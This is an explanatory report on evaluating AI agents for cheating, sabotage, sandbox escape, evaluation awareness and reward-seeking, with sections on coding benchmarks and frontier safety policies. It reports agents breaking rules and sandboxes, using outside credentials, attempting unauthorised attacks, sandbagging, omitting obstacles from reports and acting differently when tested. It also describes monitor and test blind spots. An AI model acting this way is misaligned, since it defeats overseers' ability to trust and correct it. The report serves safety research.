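The Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The differences between companies are so large that they are unlikely to be due to chance. But a low average can hide frequent cheating on a particular task. An agent that cheated in 20% of its runs on one task and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%, and a customer whose work resembled that one task would see cheating far more often than that.

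*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) gives the usual reason for caring about something as minor as a deleted file. Testing for violations this minor shows how an agent treats limits in general, but it doesn't measure sabotage, because an agent may cheat only to get a good score.

Anthropic tests what its models do in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). At that rate, we should still expect Mythos 5.2 to do this in about 31 of every 1,000 tasks with similarly weakened sandboxes.

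Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating overall but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges and checked all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models cheated 33.0% of the time, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failing, cut the rate to 8.5%. Four models cheated more with an anti-cheating instruction than without one. Some cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the computers that ran the test.

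The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern in its own hacking tests, where all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. In examples that The Decoder reproduces, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but took them anyway, and Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions. These examples are good evidence that at least some of the cheating wasn't a mistake.

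AISI used another AI model to find the cheating, and it treats its rates as minimums because that model can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes a more reliable method: planting a way to cheat in each coding task so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses it. This method can't catch cheats that the test's author didn't think of.

In September AISI measured a more dangerous kind of overstepping, attacks on the software supply chain. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), another AI model simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the result shows what the model attempts without them. Customers would normally have some protection.

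Tests of one agent at a time may also miss how cheating spreads. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. A company whose agents share a codebase should remove cheats that its reviewers reject, so that other agents don't see them.

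### How to build a sabotage evaluation

A sabotage evaluation starts with an ordinary task and adds an opportunity for harm. For example, an agent might be asked to speed up a company's payroll program, a task that gives it access to employees' bank details. The evaluator can then test whether the agent can send those details to an outsider unnoticed, or whether it tends to do so by choice.

To measure ability, the evaluator tells the agent to secretly steal the details while speeding up the program. The agent succeeds only if it completes both jobs without a human or model monitor noticing the theft. To measure tendency, the evaluator gives no such instruction and counts how often the agent does something harmful anyway.

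A high score on a test of sabotage ability doesn't show that a model is malicious, because the evaluator told it what to do. A score of zero for tendency to sabotage is less reassuring if the model couldn't have carried it out, and its more capable successor will need new tests. A model might also deliberately do badly on the ability test, which researchers call sandbagging.

In *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), an early Anthropic study, Benton and colleagues tested whether models could mislead human decision-makers, slip bugs past reviewers, hide their abilities or undermine a monitor. They concluded that minimal safeguards were enough for the models of that time. In *SHADE-Arena* (2025), Kutasov and colleagues paired longer assignments with secret side tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 27%, but its success depended heavily on private reasoning that the monitor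 couldn't read.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, when it wrote out long reasoning, completed the secret job in SHADE-Arena undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. When Anthropic told the model to act only if it was confident of success, it attempted just one of the tasks and succeeded about 35% of the time. The same instruction made it less successful on another set of tests, so Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't reliably choose to act only when it was likely to succeed.

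Evidence about the model's tendency to sabotage was mostly reassuring, with one exception. An outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview a half-finished AI research project that already contained small acts of sabotage. The model was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. This doesn't show that it would have started the sabotage itself, but the result matters because agents often take over work that other agents began.

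Mythos 5.2 is much newer, and Anthropic rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that these models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Users can't correct the result if they don't know the file was missing, though the omission may be harmless carelessness.

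### Anthropic's case that the risk is very low

The *Alignment Risk Update* assesses how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt something seriously harmful, and to succeed if it tried. It examines six routes to harm and rates each reason for confidence as weak or moderate.

| Route to harm | What the agent would do | Reasons for confidence rated "moderate" |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread underperformance | Do slightly worse work on safety research, again and again | No sign of a tendency; people check important results |
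| Targeted damage to research | Tamper with a few crucial safety experiments | No sign of a tendency; monitoring |
| Hidden flaws in code | Leave a backdoor that a later model could find | No sign of a tendency; monitoring; ordinary network security |
| Poisoned training data | Write examples that give its successor a bad goal | No sign of a tendency |
| Escape | Copy the model to an outside computer | No sign of a tendency; limited harm it could do there |
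| Unauthorised copy inside the company | Run a copy of itself without safeguards | No sign that it would use the copy for harm |

Anthropic's case on all six routes relies partly on the claim that the model doesn't tend to do such things. If that claim is wrong, all six cases become weaker together, and the one on poisoned data has only weak reasons left.

Anthropic supports the claim partly by noting that it found no hidden goals in its records of real work or its tests. It also looked for training environments that might reward a model for seeking power, and found none that worried it. A model with a hidden goal might behave well throughout, but Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview would probably have revealed one at some point, because it couldn't reliably protect even a password in a long conversation.

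This answer depends on the model being fairly bad at deception, so it will weaken as models improve. Mythos Preview already tried to look less suspicious in a test of AI research skill. It had several unfairly good answers to choose from and deliberately submitted one with a lower score.

Anthropic also argues that a model that attacks once would probably attack again, giving monitors more chances to catch it. If a model has many good opportunities and chooses at random whether to attack each time, then even at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, there is a 63% chance that it attacks never or at least twice. This is correct, but in more than half of those cases the model never attacks. If a model with that rate attacks at all, the chance that it attacks only once is about 58%, though a model that attacked more often would be easier to catch.

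Anthropic thinks that if Mythos Preview created a backdoor, it would most likely be as a side effect of a shortcut. An agent might work around a security rule to finish its job and leave the opening behind, or start an unauthorised copy of itself to avoid a usage limit. Overstepping can therefore cause the same damage as sabotage, so a developer has good reason to reduce it even if its models never intend harm.

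Anthropic concluded that the overall risk from Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models", although it considered the model its best-behaved so far. The company compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a beginner but takes clients to more dangerous places.

### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 300 opportunities for sabotage and it takes none. If its true rate of sabotage were 1%, the chance of this result would be

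0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Three hundred clean runs are just enough to reject a rate of 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. They aren't enough to reject a rate of 0.5%, which would produce a clean result about 22% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate that can't be rejected after a clean result is about 3 divided by the number of runs.

If agents wrote all of the 30,000 or so daily changes to Anthropic's main code repository and sabotaged 1% of them, they would make 300 bad changes a day. The real number would be much lower because most changes offer no useful opportunity for sabotage, but a single well-placed one could be enough to cause serious harm. To rule out a sabotage rate of one in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 runs with no sabotage.

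This calculation also assumes that the test runs represent real work. If an agent would commit sabotage only after gaining access to a certain system, and no test includes that system, even a million clean runs would give no evidence about that risk.

### When the model suspects a test

Models increasingly recognise when they may be in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI's latest model also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

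Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of 300 runs. Only the other 12 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If all 12 are clean, that is still consistent with a sabotage rate as high as 22% in such runs. This is the worst case, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. But without further evidence, the evaluator can't tell whether suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

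Better training probably explains much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test, but some of it may come from Mythos 5.2 behaving more carefully when it suspects it is being tested. The model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

One response is to make tests more realistic, because a model has much less reason to suspect a test if everything it sees came from real work. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic connected the model to working tools on isolated computers. Some tests also included copies of the company's code and records of real coding sessions.

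Researchers also look for the pattern of internal activity that appears when a model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. In Mythos Preview, this modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, including cooperation with harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. That is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic had no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that was hiding something, and didn't use the method in its most realistic tests.

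Anthropic relied most on records of its staff's real work with the model, where the model could not recognise a test and change its behaviour because there was no test. But ordinary work contains few of the strange or extreme situations in which a model might misbehave. The company can also collect these records only after people start using the model, and by then an agent may already have done harm.

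Evaluators can also check their own methods by training a model to misbehave and seeing whether colleagues catch it. Anthropic did this four times. Audits found the problem in the earlier exercises but missed it in the latest, in which the model put bugs into code only after it had used the same memory file across several sessions. The company's monitoring would still have caught the bugs.

### Training a model to please its grader

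A model may learn to behave well in tests without a secret plan. Developers hope that reinforcement learning teaches it to do what users want, but it may instead learn to get high scores from the grader. The two usually lead to the same behavior.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted.

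The comparison is good evidence that this kind of training produces the tendency, because all the versions came from the same run. It doesn't show how strong the tendency is in released models, which also go through safety training, and o3 is now an old model.

The mathematical framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) predicts that if total computing power stays the same, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model makes 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly across 10 environments. A habit that helps in only one environment gets 1,000 chances to grow stronger, but with 1,000 environments it would get only 10. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, so it gets 10,000 chances in both cases.

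This matters for developers that aim at code, since they rely heavily on automatic grading and may use millions of environments. Varied training also has advantages, because a model that practises in only a few environments may learn tricks that fail elsewhere. Helping the user also works everywhere if graders reliably reward it. The danger arises when they don't, as when OpenAI's grader accepted answers based on the hospital data. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks similar rewards for undetected cheating may have led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

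A model that tries to please its grader may not be trying to sabotage anything or harm anyone, but it will overstep when it predicts a better score and behave well when it predicts a penalty. It will therefore tend to pass any safety test it recognises. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish it from a model that respects its limits, but a test like Højmark's can, because in that test the grader and the user want different things.

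## Which dangerous capabilities do coding benchmarks miss?

Developers usually announce a new coding agent with its scores on coding benchmarks, which are standard sets of programming tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company also uses such scores to help make decisions about deployment and safety. If dangerous abilities always rose and fell with programming skill, a developer could judge the danger from the coding score and skip many expensive tests.

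### How a coding benchmark works

SWE-bench and its successors use problems that people have already solved in real projects. The model receives a problem report and the code from before the repair, and writes a change (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). A program applies the change and runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the change fixes the problem. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

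SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of the original SWE-bench tasks that software engineers checked in 2024, all in Python. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks. Its public set contains 731 tasks in four languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Terminal-Bench covers command-line work. LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests and records their release dates, so an evaluator can use only problems newer than a model's training data. This makes memorised answers much less likely, but contest problems are short and don't resemble maintaining a large program.

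Two newer tests are harder. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, can give an agent weeks to rebuild a real program from scratch. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports the best MirrorCode score so far. FrontierCode, from Cognition, judges code by the standards a company would apply before using it, and its result comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. R&D World (2026) collected the other scores in the table. All the scores date from mid-2026, and newer models have come out since.

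| Benchmark | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% |
| MirrorCode | best model tested | 56% |
| FrontierCode | Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% |

Claude Fable 5 can do 80% of the tasks on one software engineering test and 29% on another, so even for programming, a single score is not very informative without knowing what the tasks involve.

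### Leaked answers and faulty tests

OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests require a function name that the problem report never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed.

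The faulty tasks OpenAI found amount to about 82 of the 500. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, but Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so it must have passed at least about 60 of them. It may be good at guessing what a test's author wanted, and it may also have seen the answers, since the tasks come from public projects that developers use as training data.

OpenAI found clear signs of such leaks in older models from three companies. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of the original fixes. One task required a setting called "edit_only" that wasn't in the problem report, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the project's release history. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

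OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an audit led OpenAI to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some faults make a model look worse than it is, such as tests that reject correct solutions, while others make it look better, such as tests that accept a half-finished repair. Someone deciding whether to replace programmers should worry more about scores that are too high, but for a safety decision, a score that is too low is usually the more dangerous mistake.

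Faulty tasks can also stop a benchmark from distinguishing between good models well before any model scores 100%. ExploitGym, for example, asks models to exploit 898 real software flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the kind of attack it requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as full marks. On several of the benchmarks first used to compare Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, scores were close to this kind of ceiling, which helped hide Mythos Preview's lead at writing exploits.

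### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Even a fair test checks only part of what a project needs. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Some rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

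Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers accepted only 68% of those. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores.

The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each agent had one attempt and could not respond to feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The discount also applies much less to cyber-attacks than to ordinary programming, because an attacker's program needs to work only once and doesn't have to be clean enough to maintain for years.

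### What a one-week time horizon means

METR measures programming ability by the length of task a model can complete, much as the AI Security Institute does for hacking. It usually pays skilled people to do each task, times them, and then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the model should succeed at half of 40-hour tasks, 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do. The agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

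METR's updated results from November 2026 show that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could make horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon might really be 17 hours or 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 models to show that going from 3 minutes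 to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Most of METR's original tasks were self-contained and had answers that a program could check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

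OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similarly uneven results in the company's own work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. They completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

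*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with horizons projected from benchmarks. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the projection, which uses models' scores on other benchmarks, but real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Hacking gives quick, clear feedback, so METR's horizons may be a better guide to hacking than to research.

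### Do other abilities rise with coding scores?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI measured the correlation between model rankings on pairs of benchmarks, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as coding and mathematics.

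Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension accounts for about half of the variation in scores across many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this agreement between benchmarks to put models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed that scores on many safety benchmarks also rose with general capability, and warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

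Squaring the correlation between two scores gives the share of the variation in one that the other can predict, so even a strong correlation of 0.8 predicts only 64% of the variation and leaves 36% unexplained. Suppose models' biology scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If we predict them from coding scores with a 0.8 correlation, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 9 points (15 × √0.36). A model predicted to get 50% in biology could then reasonably score anywhere from 32% to 68%. With a correlation of 0.68, the range is about 28% to 72%. Epoch AI's figures compare rankings, so this calculation applies to them only roughly.

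Something other than a shared ability may also explain the correlation. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading skill because older children have bigger feet and read better, but among ten-year-olds it predicts almost nothing. Similarly, newer AI models use more computing power and are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, which inflates the correlations, whereas benchmarks that cover only recent models might rank some of them differently.

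*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why scores on different benchmarks rise together. There may be one underlying ability, so improving a model at programming also improves it at everything else. A coding-first company will then get dangerous abilities in other fields whether it wants them or not. Or the abilities may be largely separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. In that case, the company will get dangerous abilities in other fields mainly if it trains for them.

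The article finds some weak evidence for the second explanation. After the general dimension is removed, a smaller one remains, on which the Claude models of 2024 and 2025 scored highest. Those models were unusually good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's early focus on coding. But this dimension was only borderline significant, and those models are now old.

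Other analyses disagree about how many dimensions AI capability has. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two 2023 studies of language models' scores, one of which found a single general factor and the other three. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some tasks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so one scale of difficulty can't fit both. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the possession of many abilities. A strong general factor can't show what a model will do on an untested kind of task.

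Nearly all of the models behind these correlations were trained on a broad mixture of text. If a developer removed biology from the training data to break the link between coding and biology ability, past correlations couldn't show whether it had worked. It is safer to use a coding score as an alarm, as Magic's safety policy did. A developer has good reason to run its other tests early if the score rises suddenly, but a low score doesn't justify skipping them.

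### The parts of cognition that coding tests skip

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, following a theory that psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

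The last column of this table is a rough judgement about text-based tests such as SWE-bench.

| Ability | GPT-5's points, out of 10 | How much a typical coding test uses it |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 | Little outside computing |
| Reading and writing | 10 | A lot |
| Mathematics | 10 | Some |
| Reasoning about new problems | 7 | A lot, but hardly any reasoning about people |
| Working memory | 4 | Text only |
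| Storing long-term memories | 0 | None, because each task starts afresh |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | Some |
| Vision | 4 | Little or none |
| Hearing and speech | 6 | None |
| Speed | 3 | Little |

Vision, hearing and storing memories make up 30 of the 100 points, and a model could get almost any coding score without them. GPT-5 got no points for storing long-term memories, although it was one of the best coding models of its time. The coding tests also skip much of what falls under the other headings. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues include understanding other people's beliefs under reasoning, and knowledge of psychology under general knowledge. Both could help a model manipulate somebody.

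The score also doesn't measure danger. By design, it excludes physical skills and specialist professional knowledge, so it wouldn't show whether a model could help with laboratory work or attack a network. A model can be excellent at hacking even if it can't remember earlier conversations.

### Abilities, tendencies and effects on people

A coding test can miss a dangerous ability because none of its tasks require it. It can also miss a dangerous tendency, because the tasks give the model no opportunity to misbehave or because nobody checks how it passed. Different tests can close these gaps:

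| Kind of test | What it can find out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exam in a dangerous subject | Whether the model has the knowledge | Whether people can use that knowledge |
| Trial with people | Whether the model changes what people do or believe | What newer models would do, and rare harms |
| Task with instructions to cause harm | Whether the model can do it | Whether it would choose to |
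| Task with an opportunity for harm but no such instructions | Whether the model tends to do it | How it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |

**Practical biology.** GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came close to experts on some written questions about laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps people do such work. The 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models and the rest with only the internet. About 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, which isn't a significant difference.

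The trial is good evidence that an AI model's high exam scores don't guarantee it can make novices competent in the laboratory. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Combining results from the separate tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models date from mid-2025. A trial like this takes months, so its results will usually apply to models that developers have already replaced.

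**Persuasion and manipulation.** *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how far conversations with 19 models moved the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions up to 27%, larger gains than those from using a bigger model. Two models with the same coding score could therefore differ a lot in persuasiveness, depending on how their developers finished training them.

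The experimenters told the models to be persuasive, so the results measure how persuasive the models can be. To test whether a model tends to manipulate people, experimenters could ask it to recommend one of two products and see whether it manipulates the customer.

Emotional dependence doesn't fit neatly into ability or tendency, because it develops in the user over many conversations. Coding benchmarks miss it because they have no user who could become dependent. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and dependence, and spent less time with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use as well as the other way round.

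This is probably a low priority for a tool that only edits programs. It matters more when a company offers the same agent to people who came for conversation, as OpenAI planned to do by bringing the Codex agent to ChatGPT.

**Deception.** A coding agent that secretly cheats can score higher on a benchmark than an honest one, so the score can reward the deception an evaluator wants to detect. The MASK benchmark (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty more directly. Each test uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then a prompt that pressures it to say something else. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts that belief, so mistakes are not counted as lies. In the tests, larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

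This kind of test detects a tendency to lie under pressure, but it can't show whether a model could keep a deception going through a long project. The sabotage evaluations in the previous section measure that ability.

**Long operations against active defenders.** Hacking is the dangerous capability closest to programming, but coding scores can still be a poor measure of how fast the danger is growing. Irregular's CyScenarioBench measures how often a model completes an entire simulated hacking operation.

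| Model | SWE-bench Pro | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 77.8% | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | 36.7% |

Between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, the coding score rose by about a sixth, while the success rate on complete operations more than doubled. This may be partly because small improvements at each step compound over a long operation. A model that completes each step of a 20-step attack 90% of the time finishes the whole attack about 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes about 36% of the time.

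GPT-6.2 Astra took over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every run, but no security team was trying to stop it. A defender can cut off a stolen account or disconnect a computer, so an attacker has to stay unnoticed and change plans when something stops working. Only one of the fifteen or so cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI collected explicitly concerns defence, and it tests whether models can write rules for detecting attacks.

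A more direct test would put an agent and a human security team on the same network and measure what the agent achieves before the team shuts it out. Each run would need several skilled people for hours or days. METR can in theory finish about 1,000 runs of its automatically scored tasks in a day, which helps explain why coding scores are much easier to find.

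## Do safety frameworks and laws fit a system meant only for code?

Magic, the startup that wants an AI software engineer to build better AI, uses a coding score to trigger safety requirements. Under its AGI Readiness Policy, if one of its models scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before it releases such a model or does much further development. If the tests aren't ready, it has promised to halt development until they are. These terms appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies.

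Magic named four threats and described roughly how capable a model would have to be before each required strong safeguards:

- **Cyber-attack:** The model makes it at least 10 times cheaper for an expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. Another sign is that a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power has a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure.
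- **Automated AI research:** The model dramatically speeds up AI progress or can replace senior researchers.
- **Autonomous replication:** Given a copy of itself and told to survive, the model could pay its own way through cybercrime and make as many further copies as it liked.
- **Biological weapons:** With the model's help, a non-expert could make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert could make a new biological threat. Magic listed this one only as a possibility.

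Apart from making biological weapons, a model could do all of this by writing and running programs, so the list suits a coding company.

### When the 50% trigger goes wrong

The trigger can start testing too early. A small model trained heavily on contest puzzles might score above 50% and still be unable to break into any computer system. Magic would then run unnecessary tests, which would do little harm unless the tests weren't ready and development stopped for months.

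It is more dangerous for the rule to trigger too late than too early. The rule applies at the end of a training run, but a model already runs commands during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's agents first got out of their sandbox during training. A model may also be mediocre at contest puzzles but very good at long operations, which depend partly on persistence and on the harness around the model. If Magic improved the harness after measuring the score, the agent would become more dangerous without triggering the rule.

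In some cases the trigger might not fire. A model that has only finished pretraining can know a great deal about code but do badly on contest questions until further training teaches it to answer them. A model that would solve 52% of problems in the long run also has about a one in five chance of scoring 50% or less on a set of 400. LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems, so a score of 50% may reflect different levels of ability in different years unless the company fixes which problems count.

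Magic also promised to test any model that exceeds the current frontier in coding before releasing it publicly, which partly covers these gaps. The promise doesn't apply to models the company doesn't release publicly.

Other frameworks use different triggers. METR has written a template for companies behind the frontier that combines a threshold for general capability with separate thresholds for early signs of particular hazards. Microsoft repeats its initial assessment at least every six months. A fixed schedule is crude, but it prompts a new assessment even if every benchmark is misleading.

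### What became of the policy

METR's index of published policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed Magic's policy in December 2025, but without the "last updated" entry it had for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. METR's comparison from the same month quotes only two example safeguards from Magic's policy, refusing harmful requests and monitoring the model's output, and a promise to publish the full set later. Magic had apparently not finished the policy by then, and there is no public sign that it has since.

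That doesn't mean Magic broke its promises. It doesn't seem to have published a LiveCodeBench score, so outsiders can't tell whether any of its models has passed the 50% that triggers its policy. SuperFreshAI (2026), a directory of AI companies and not a strong source, listed no public product from Magic in June 2026, so the promises about release may never have applied. Magic's recent pretraining results suggest that it could train a model that scores well above 50%, but pretraining results don't trigger the policy.

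### The thresholds a coding system would reach first

Nine of the twelve policies METR compared set capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development. The table gives the lowest relevant thresholds in four of these policies. Unusually, Microsoft's includes a threshold that a model can reach through coding alone.

| Policy | Cyber-attack | Automated AI research | What the company must do |
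|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Secure the model during development and add safeguards before release |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | No fixed threshold, only continuing assessment | Can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Add stronger safeguards, with interim measures until they are ready |
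| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Has sped up AI progress well beyond historical rates | Judge the safeguards and security adequate before further development or release |
| Microsoft | Gives real help to attackers of low to medium skill | Does the vast majority of coding tasks as well as experts | Reduce the risk to "medium", or pause |

A model with few abilities outside programming would almost certainly reach a cybersecurity threshold first. But real coding models have other abilities too, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "High" in biology first.

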